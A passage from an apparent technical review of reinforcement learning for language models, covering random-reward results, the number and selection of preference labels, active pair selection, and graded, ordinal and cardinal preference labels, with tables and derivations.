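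*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's choices less varied, and that the bias from clipping is too weak for the model to learn from. On this view, strong models gain because most of their answers are correct, so random rewards seldom reinforce a mistake. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

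Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

### Results with other models

Most of these results come from Qwen models, and the effects are weaker in other models. In TinyLoRA training, Llama needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and it barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Training on Wang and colleagues' single problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, though training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%. Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards seldom helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes harmed them, while correct rewards improved OLMo substantially.

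However, random rewards sometimes work outside the Qwen family. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. For a version saved soon after developers had switched to more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of this gain. Across twelve versions from this stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

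In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took one version of the model from just before the switch in data and another from soon after it, and trained both on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. This difference must come from the models, so the account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which depends on how many of the sampled answers are correct, can't explain it alone.

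### Why so few bits can be enough

One explanation for large gains from so little feedback is that the information in a reward is about success itself. Another is that the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so it needs only a small correction. Similarly, when developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining, the updates become less noisy and the model improves quickly because it can learn finer details. Agents that learned video games from scratch had no pretraining and needed enormous amounts of play.

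There is strong evidence that a small correction is enough, at least in mathematics. A 208-bit update can achieve most of what full training does, and a model's score can double with a single 4-bit answer. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest that the model already has the knowledge and mainly needs to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

The value of the bits in a reward is a less convincing explanation. Random rewards can also produce gains, and well-targeted information can't explain those gains because random rewards contain no information about success. Even correct rewards produce noisy updates when they score only the whole answer. Together, the two explanations account better for the small size of the update than for the number of episodes needed to find it.

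If most of a model's ability has to come from pretraining, reinforcement learning should fail when the starting model almost never succeeds. Wang and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Training on a single problem raised the MATH500 score by 28 points or more for most of the problems, but by only 9 for one that was too hard for the model and by 18 for one whose answer key was wrong. The model almost never earned a reward on either of these two problems, and the entropy bonus could account for both gains.

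In Mao and colleagues' experiments, an OLMo-2 version saved after 34 billion tokens of pretraining gained only 0.4 points on arithmetic, even with correct rewards. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still answered only 2.5% of the problems correctly before reinforcement learning, but correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points. A starting accuracy of 2.5% would yield about one success in every 40 attempts, enough for training to make progress.

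Models with the same starting accuracy can improve by very different amounts. Two versions of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5%, but with the same training on correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. Mao and colleagues measured starting accuracy with the model always choosing its most likely next token, so the two may have succeeded at different rates when sampling answers during training. The gap may also reflect differences in what they had already learned about arithmetic but couldn't yet use reliably.

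## Experiments on the number and choice of preference labels

Pretraining gives a model most of its abilities, but it still needs labels to learn which answers people want. Developers can collect more labels or choose more carefully what people compare. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on collecting more labels in *Does RLHF Scale?*, concluding that RLHF gains less from extra data and computation than pretraining does, and that its gains soon level off.

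### More prompts without more labels

Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models, starting from fine-tuned versions of the GLM language model with 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, they raised the smallest policy's average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.5 using four answers per prompt, and to 53.6 using 16. Larger policies gained less, with the improvement on reasoning tasks falling from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

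Their evidence that more data barely helps comes from training policies on more than 200,000 prompts. Scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then almost levelled off, although the reward model's scores for the answers kept rising. But the reward model stayed the same, so the extra prompts added episodes but no preference labels. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also varied prompts, and found that performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%.

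The reward model improved when Hou and colleagues gave it more data. They used up to 11,000 mathematics questions with 5 to 40 solutions each, and tested how well the reward model could pick the best of several new solutions. The variety of questions mattered most. With 55,000 examples in total, five solutions to each of 11,000 questions produced a better reward model than 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions.

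The labels in that test marked solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not apply to human preferences. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, policies did better with a 9-billion-parameter reward model than with a 32-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfitted the noise in human labels.

### Four ways to collect labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, varies the number of preference labels directly and measures how performance rises under four methods of collecting them. The paper cites Hou and colleagues as evidence that far more preference data brings only insignificant gains, though they observed that plateau when adding prompts.

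The policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model previously trained on example answers but not with RLHF. Training uses 200,000 prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science, with one label per prompt. Another 1,000 prompts are for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

The labels come from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores two answers, converts the difference in scores into a Bradley–Terry probability, and picks a winner at random with that probability, so it sometimes chooses the answer with the lower score. The same simulator also measures success by a policy's win rate, the average probability it assigns to the policy's answer being preferred to the starting model's.

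| Method | Source of the compared answers | Training schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | One round, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Fresh start from the original model at each replacement |
| Online RLHF | Current policy, random pairs | Small update after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy, pairs chosen to be informative | Small update after every 64 labels |

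Collecting labels online keeps them relevant as the policy's answers change, but sampling from the current policy may not be enough if its answers are rarely new. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that training should deliberately encourage unfamiliar answers, because a model is unlikely to produce a new and correct proof by chance.

For each labelled prompt, the online method samples 16 answers and has the simulator compare two of them. It updates the reward model with the result, then trains the policy on the compared pair and on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It also trains the policy on another 64 prompts without collecting labels for them. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent parameters instead of a frozen copy, so it can move far from the starting model over a long run.

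Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, using the labels to update the policy directly. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method with a reward model.

### A small constant that prevents collapse

Online RLHF often improves a policy for a while and then makes it suddenly worse. Developers can lower the learning rate or go back to an earlier version, but in these experiments both remedies led to lower win rates than a small change to the update rule. The rule multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by

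$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon ,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer beats the other one in its pair. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ is the change, which Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*.

Suppose $p$ is 0.8 for the better answer, and so 0.2 for the worse one. Without the constant $\epsilon$, the multipliers are +0.30 and −0.30. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25, so training raises the probability of the better answer a little more strongly than it lowers that of the worse one.

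The benefit may come from how the policy samples. Adding a constant is like lowering the baseline, which would leave the average update unchanged if the answers were sampled at random from the policy's full distribution. But the policy chooses each token from only its five most likely options, so reinforcing the sampled tokens moves probability toward those options and away from the thousands of unlikely ones. Without the constant, pushing down poor answers can shift probability to strange text that the policy never samples during training, and that the reward model therefore never scores.

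### Choosing the pair to ask about

Information-directed exploration adds 100 small networks to the reward model that each score an answer. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the labels. Training brings the networks' scores closer together for answers similar to those in past comparisons. For unfamiliar answers, the random parts keep the scores apart, so their disagreement measures the reward model's uncertainty. The networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

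The 16 answers to a prompt form 120 pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 networks predicts the probability that the first answer will win. The method then requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance.

This differs from picking the pair whose average predicted preference is closest to 0.5. If half the networks predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the label provides 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. If every network predicts 0.5, the label is just as hard to predict but provides no such information, because the networks all make the same prediction.

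One prompt in the experiment asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and choosing between them shows which reading the labeler considers correct. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this approach, with algorithms that weigh expected reward against expected information.

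### Fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. Online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, but Asghari and colleagues quantify the reduction in labels only for information-directed exploration. They put the gains from earlier active selection methods at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

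The number of episodes fell much less than the number of labels. Offline RLHF generates about four answers per label, two for the comparison and two for training the policy. The online methods generate about 32, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for an unlabelled one. Therefore, 200,000 offline labels require roughly 800,000 answers and 20,000 online labels require 640,000, so the savings are mostly in human effort rather than computation.

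To predict what would happen with more labels, Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. At $n = a$, the curve gives a win rate of 50%, a tie with the starting model. The exponent $b$ determines how fast the remaining losses shrink, since ten times as many labels divide the loss rate by $10^b$. If $b$ were 0.3, a tenfold increase would halve the losses, for example by raising the win rate from 80% to 90%.

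From these curves, they project that a million labels with information-directed exploration would match a billion with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. The two methods have equal win rates when

$$\left(\frac{n_{\text{on}}}{a_{\text{on}}}\right)^{b_{\text{on}}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{off}}}{a_{\text{off}}}\right)^{b_{\text{off}}} .$$

Taking logarithms gives a straight line relating $\log n_{\text{off}}$ to $\log n_{\text{on}}$, with a slope of $b_{\text{on}}/b_{\text{off}}$. The two quoted gains are two points on this line: 20,000 labels match 200,000, and a million match a billion. Hence

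$$\frac{b_{\text{on}}}{b_{\text{off}}} = \frac{\log(10^9 / 200{,}000)}{\log(10^6 / 20{,}000)} = \frac{\log 5{,}000}{\log 50} \approx 2.2 .$$

The gain therefore grows roughly as $n_{\text{on}}^{1.2}$, so each tenfold increase in labels multiplies it by about 15. If the gain is 10-fold at 20,000 labels, it would reach about 230 at a million labels when the ratio of the exponents is 1.8, and about 70 when the ratio is 1.5. If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay at 10 however many labels developers collected.

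### How far to trust the two gains

The 1,000-fold estimate relies on extending the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, a factor of 5,000. The online method didn't reach a million labels either, because the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts. The formula also assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. A 9-billion-parameter policy may reach a ceiling first, as the reasoning models of Khatri and colleagues did. If information-directed exploration levelled off early, the gain would stop growing.

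The 10-fold gain was measured with a simulated labeler, which has a single set of preferences and follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the reward models assume. Human labelers disagree about which answers are good, so a method that looks for disagreement among its networks might use labels on questions of taste that more labels would not settle. The simulator also serves as the judge, so some of the gain may come from learning the simulator's peculiarities.

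Asghari and colleagues also built and tuned the offline baseline themselves, and it is weaker than collecting fresh labels as the policy improves, which Meta did for Llama 2. A developer that already does this would probably reduce the number of labels it needs by less than a factor of ten.

Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results, so independent replication would be difficult. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

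### A test in which random pairs did as well

The closest independent test found little benefit from active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using an online form of DPO. It collected comparisons of the current policy's answers throughout training and varied only the method of choosing pairs. Reward models and GPT-5 models provided the labels and measured the win rates.

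Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. When GPT-5 models judged the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, policies trained on random pairs beat the starting model 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 49% to 52% for active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's answers are informative enough for random pairs to work well.

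But their selection rule was very different from DeepMind's. It first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in estimated reward. If the estimates are accurate, the label for such a pair is predictable and adds little information. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that a similar rule did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that the rule helps early in training, when many estimates are wrong, but later picks pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

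Oh and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against that rule but weak evidence against choosing pairs by disagreement. Oh and colleagues also trained without a separate reward model, an approach that Asghari and colleagues found uncompetitive.

Active selection sometimes made training more stable. When Gemma-2B learned to give harmless answers with a safety reward model as judge, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The drop came from runs that collapsed, and results varied widely across the three runs. But on a general instruction-following task, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

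These collapses also show that using one model as both labeler and judge can be misleading. In one Gemma-2B run, all 16 sampled answers were empty after 500 steps, yet the win rate was above 70%. DeepMind's simulator is much stronger than the reward model in that run, and the published sample answers are sensible. But only an independent judge could show how much of the improvement people would notice.

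Active selection also took 20 times as long per cycle of labelling and training, 181 seconds instead of 9. If each cycle covers 64 labels, this adds less than 3 seconds per label on one processor. The delay matters when a model supplies the labels almost instantly, but much less when a person has to read two answers.

### Other ways to choose comparisons

Chess tournaments often use the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar records so that few games have an obvious winner. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, applied this idea in a simulation with 100 items, each with a hidden quality score. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, favors comparisons with high Fisher information, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the first item wins. This value is highest when the two items are evenly matched.

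Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the standard method with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. This reduction of about 86% may not carry over to language models. Each item takes part in 50 of the 2,500 comparisons, whereas an answer in RLHF may appear in only one, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. The method also needs several rounds of labelling, because each round's pairs depend on earlier results.

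Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prioritize labeling pairs of answers whose order is still in doubt. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so it is fairly clear which answer people prefer. Zhao and Jun's rule would therefore select the second pair for labeling, while a rule that targets the largest uncertainty would select the first.

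In theory, choosing pairs adaptively can save many labels. For example, 99 of 100 unrelated pairs might have a reward gap of 1 and the other a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method needs about 10,000 labels to order every pair correctly if it spreads them evenly, and about 200 if it stops labeling each pair once its order is clear.

Zhao and Jun tested the rule on recorded human choices from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. They kept a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model frozen and trained only a linear scoring layer. With the same number of labels, the reward model trained on their rule's selections predicted people's choices more accurately than models trained on labels selected at random or by four other rules. The reward model then picked the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models also scored these picks higher on average,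 but some of the differences were within statistical error. The human choices made this test more realistic than a simulation, but the experiment didn't train a policy.

Changing how the model writes the answers can also make comparisons more informative. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a model write answers that branch like a tree, so that many share an opening and differ only later. These answers have the same advantage as the continuations of a shared text that Ziegler and colleagues used.

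Qiu and colleagues collected about 20,000 labels from GPT-4 for branching answers, which share openings, and the same number for independently written ones. Policies trained with the branching-answer labels won an average of 65% of comparisons against policies trained with the others. The win rate was 74% for conversation, 63% for school mathematics and 58% for summarizing dialogues. Labelers who skipped the shared openings would also read about 21% less text. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons, and the experiment didn't measure how many labels for independently written answers would have given the same result.

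ActiveDPO selects response pairs unlike those already labeled. Lin and colleagues calculate how labeling each candidate pair would change the policy's parameters, and they favor pairs that would change them in directions earlier labels haven't covered. In each round, they chose 50 of 3,000 pairs and had a reward model label them. Across three models and two tasks, their policies generally earned higher average rewards than policies trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. In one test with Llama-2-7B, the advantage had largely disappeared by the last round. They expect selection to matter less for larger models and very noisy data.

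The most useful labels also depend on the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different examples, then trained each copy separately on three sets of preference data. One set gave the best results for one copy and the worst for the other. Developers who reuse labels for later models may therefore lose some of the benefit of choosing them carefully.

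## Experiments with graded preference labels

Developers can also ask labelers whether the answer they picked is slightly better or much better, which labelers can usually judge without extra reading. More levels let a label carry more information, but training benefits only if labelers use the levels consistently and the loss function takes them into account. In tests with human labels, graded labels have usually improved reward models by a few percentage points or less, and the evidence that they improve policies is weaker.

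### Training on the strength of a preference

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's labelers rated each chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the rejected one. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. Standard training ignores the rating and minimizes $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$. Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from $\Delta$, with larger margins for stronger preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, which is like repeating the strongly rated pairs in the data. Soft labels replace the binary label with a probability $p$ that the chosen answer is better.

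The last two columns of the table show how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart when the chosen answer already leads by 3 points.

| Method | Loss | Settings, strongest rating to weakest | Push, strongest rating | Push, weakest rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ | none | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Margin | $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$ | 3, 2, 1, 0 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
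| Scaled | $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$ | 3, 2, 1 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| Soft labels | $-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$ | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

With a margin of 3, the loss pushes as hard at a 3-point gap as standard training does when the two scores are equal. Scaling triples the push for the strongest rating. Soft labels set a target gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 2.9 points for the strongest rating and 0.6 for the weakest, so training shrinks any gap that is too large for its rating. The soft-label probabilities in the table are an example from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) calculated such probabilities from the difference in quality between two answers. Its method outperformed the baselines on two common benchmarks, with both human and AI feedback,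 and was less prone to overfitting.

Meta found that margins made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs where one response was clearly better. The final model agreed with labelers on 80.7% of pairs rated significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those rated negligibly better or unsure. Margins also split the reward model's scores into a high cluster and a low one, and *Llama 2* warns that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the score distribution.

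*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that labelers still chose among four levels, but Meta trained only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". Lambert notes that Meta also dropped the margin because its gains diminished with scale.

Weak preferences may be less reliable. In the HelpSteer2 data, the answer shown second won 25% more often than the first among slight preferences, but only 6% more often among stronger ones. Order may have influenced annotators when the answers were close in quality, though stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. But discarding weak preferences wastes more labels as models improve. During the Llama 2 project, the share of pairs rated negligibly better or unsure rose as the chat models got better.

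### A comparison on the same human labels

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model with each loss on the same 6,766 pairs. They tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They also trained policies directly on the pairs with matching versions of DPO.

| Test | Standard | Margin | Scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
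| RewardBench, trained on preferences only | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| RewardBench, trained on separate ratings first | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Arena Hard, DPO policy | 52.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO policy | 40.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |

Scaling improved the reward model's RewardBench score by about 1 point. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so chance would move a score by about half a point. Scaling had no measurable benefit for the policies, since their Arena Hard scores have an uncertainty of nearly 3 points. The training method mattered far more, and a policy trained with REINFORCE and the best reward model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard.

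For the separate ratings in the table's second row, labelers scored each answer on its own, on a five-point scale. A reward model trained only on those ratings for helpfulness reached 93.0, about the same as scaled preferences. The two formats also contain different information. When two answers had the same rating, labelers still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. This may be why combining the formats gave the best result.

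### When finer labels reduce noise

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, work out a condition under which finer labels are sure to help. They turn each label into a number $Z$. With two levels, 1 means that the first answer is better and 0 that the second is. A third level, 0.5, represents a tie, and a five-level scale adds 0.25 and 0.75 for slight preferences. Let $z$ be the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Their one assumption is that labels are unbiased on every scale:

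$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = z .$$

Training uses the soft-label loss, with $Z$ as the probability that the first answer is better. This loss is linear in $Z$, so its average depends only on the average label. All unbiased scales have the same average label, so they would produce the same reward model with unlimited data. With limited data, a finer scale helps because its labels vary less around that average. Liu and colleagues prove that Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise, is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones. Lower complexity gives a stronger guarantee of accuracy on new data.

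Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer, so $z = 0.8$. If labelers use only the two levels nearest to 0.8, $a$ and $b$, the assumption determines how often they use each, and the variance of a label is $(b - z)(z - a)$. The last column gives the number of labels needed to measure the share for this one pair with a standard error of 0.05.

| Levels | Labels given | Variance | Labels needed |
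| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 (20%), 1 (80%) | 0.16 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.5 (40%), 1 (60%) | 0.06 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.75 (80%), 1 (20%) | 0.01 | 4 |

These are the lowest variances the assumption allows. If labelers with a five-level scale used only 0 and 1, the variance would stay at 0.16. The reduction applies to repeated labels for one pair, but a reward model also needs a variety of pairs, which finer labels don't provide.

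With two levels, the assumption requires only a representative sample of labelers who report their own preferences. That isn't enough with five levels. In the example, one person in five prefers the second answer, yet every label in the last row favors the first, so those labelers would have to report how the population divides instead of their own preferences. Strength of preference can also differ from the share of people who prefer an answer. If everyone slightly prefers the first answer, its share is 100%, but honest labels would average 0.75.

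Liu and colleagues suggest telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. They compare this approach to a contest, made famous by Francis Galton, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. But the contestants were all estimating the same weight, whereas a preference label normally reports a personal opinion.

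Collecting more labels doesn't remove bias. If five-level labels had a variance of 0.01 but a bias of 0.1, binary labels would give a smaller mean squared error once the pair had more than 15 labels.

### Tests with simulated labels

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with labels that satisfy the assumption by design. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers in about 77,000 pairs. They converted each pair's score difference into a probability, then sampled two-, three- and five-level labels from it. Here the five levels were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They trained two small reward models on the labels, with five runs for each setting, and tested the models on RewardBench.

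| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. Going from three levels to five added less than 1 point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training data, all the scales gave nearly the same accuracy. The gain also depended on the loss function. With hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores once it exceeds a set margin, going from two levels to five improved Llama's RewardBench score by 0.8 points instead of 4.3.

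In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on held-out pairs rose by about 1 point for both models. On RewardBench, Gemma improved from 83.2% to 84.9% and Llama hardly changed. With 50% ties, both models scored slightly lower on RewardBench than with none. Training only on ties gave accuracies below 50%, because a reward model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

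Ties had a larger effect on the reward model's confidence. Gemma's cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, was 6.5 without ties and 0.6 with 25% ties. The sampling procedure probably explains the difference. When 80% of people prefer the first answer, the three-level procedure produces ties and wins for that answer but no losses. Removing the ties leaves only wins, so the reward model becomes almost certain about a preference that one person in five doesn't share. Discarding weak preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, could cause similar overconfidence.

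### Learning what the levels mean

Developers usually choose margins, weights and soft-label probabilities by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, to learn the meaning of each level from the data. On a seven-level scale from −3 to 3, six thresholds divide the possible score gaps into seven intervals. If a label's interval runs from $a$ to $b$, the loss is

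$$-\log\big[\sigma(b - \Delta) - \sigma(a - \Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is now the first answer's score minus the second's. Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the first answer leads by 2 points. The model then predicts a 27% chance that a labeler will call it much better, 35% for better and 20% for slightly better. The remaining 18% covers ties and preferences for the second answer. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores, and a penalty on large thresholds keeps both from growing without limit.

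Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal regression with margins, scaling and soft labels, using three language models, two sets of human labels and two benchmarks. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the best version of ordinal regression scored 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for scaling, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. It beat all three in seven of the combinations. Each result comes from a single training run, and the best of the older methods varied between combinations, so chance could account for much of the difference.

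These 12 comparisons don't include the standard loss, which ignores the ratings. In a separate test with one model, ordinal regression made 282 errors on RewardBench and the standard loss made 433. When the model scored the worse answer higher, that answer led by an average of 0.5 points with ordinal regression and 3.8 with the standard loss. This difference exaggerates the improvement, because the penalty on thresholds keeps all the scores small, including the correct ones.

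Ordinal regression also predicts how strong a preference is. On validation data from HelpSteer3, a newer NVIDIA dataset, it predicted the exact level for about 55% of pairs and came within one level for about 85%. On test data from HelpSteer2, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Always guessing a tie would come within one level for about 55% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, because many of the preferences are slight or absent.

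### Ranking several answers

Labelers can also give finer feedback by ranking more than two answers, as they did for InstructGPT. A ranking of $K$ answers without ties conveys at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. This is less than one bit per pair of answers, but longer rankings still convey more bits per answer read.

| Answers | Pairs | Maximum bits | Bits per answer read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
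| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

Rankings therefore make good use of the time labelers spend reading, although sorting the answers takes time too. Labelers make mistakes, and Liu and colleagues note that forcing an order on nearly tied answers adds noise. With a fixed budget, longer rankings also mean that labelers can cover fewer prompts. For Llama 2, Meta had labelers compare only two answers per prompt, mainly to collect more varied prompts.

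A ranking conveys less than the maximum if part of the order is predictable. Some of the Llama 3 data ranks three answers, with an edited version first, the chosen answer second and the rejected one last. Because the edit is meant as an improvement, its first place is predictable, and the order conveys at most about 1 bit instead of 2.6. The model may still learn much more from the text of the edit.

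### Asking what an improvement is worth

Comparisons and rankings are *ordinal* labels, which give only an order. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that training also needs *cardinal* labels, which measure how much better an answer is. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical answer, while model B improves the wording of two harmless ones. Comparisons give one win to A and two to B. A developer who cares most about safety and one who cares most about style would give the same three labels. An algorithm given only those labels has to pick the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no algorithm using only ordinal labels can always find the preferred model.

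Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this problem. Nearly everyone would choose the safe medical answer over the dangerous one, and a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both improvements a similar reward gap, even though safety matters far more.

Grades such as "much better" help, but a much better answer is not necessarily worth three slightly better ones. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay for the improvement from one answer to another, since \$5 is worth five times as much as \$1. The labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs, and the researchers divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. Training then minimizes $(\Delta - w)^2$, where $w$ is the stated amount and $\Delta$ is the model's reward gap.

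The clearest test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each policy as a whole. Training on payments favored the policy that the labeler preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO, which uses only simple comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and payments gave the better choice in 92% of them.

In a full training run on the human labels, models trained with and without payments picked the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. When larger payments counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on payments also raised the win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard from 3.8% to 5.9%. It lowered accuracy on pairs that differed only in style from 66.7% to 55.6%, as one would expect if it prioritizes more important differences.

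Whitfill and Slocum also suggest that cardinal labels would be better even if developers could collect only a tenth as many. This estimate comes from a simulation in which training on exact reward gaps did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000, a ratio of about one to seven. The simulated labels had no noise, and human estimates of value would be much less precise. The same reward model also supplied the labels and scored the results.

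Reward models can also learn something about quality levels from comparisons alone. When Meta asked people to rate answers on a seven-point scale, the scores from its Llama 2 reward models tracked the ratings well. This is consistent with the theorem, because a quality rating doesn't measure how much a prompt matters.

### Consistency and the cost of finer labels

Labelers often disagree about the strength of a preference. For HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3, without a tie option. Wang and colleagues found a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.49 for the raw labels. This measure of agreement is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

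To clean the data, the researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, discarded pairs on which those three still differed widely, and then discarded pairs whose average judgement rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.88, partly because this procedure removes disagreement by design. It also removed roughly three pairs in ten, so each remaining pair required about four to seven judgements. The same number of judgements could have labelled some 30,000 to 50,000 pairs once each, instead of producing 7,118 graded pairs.

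Small errors in the strength of preference labels may do little harm. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every label in their training data one level up or down, and the RewardBench average barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.6%. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered it to 75.7%. Moving a label by one level never reverses a preference, so the results suggest that, at least on this benchmark, the direction of the labels matters much more than their exact strength and the finest distinctions add little.

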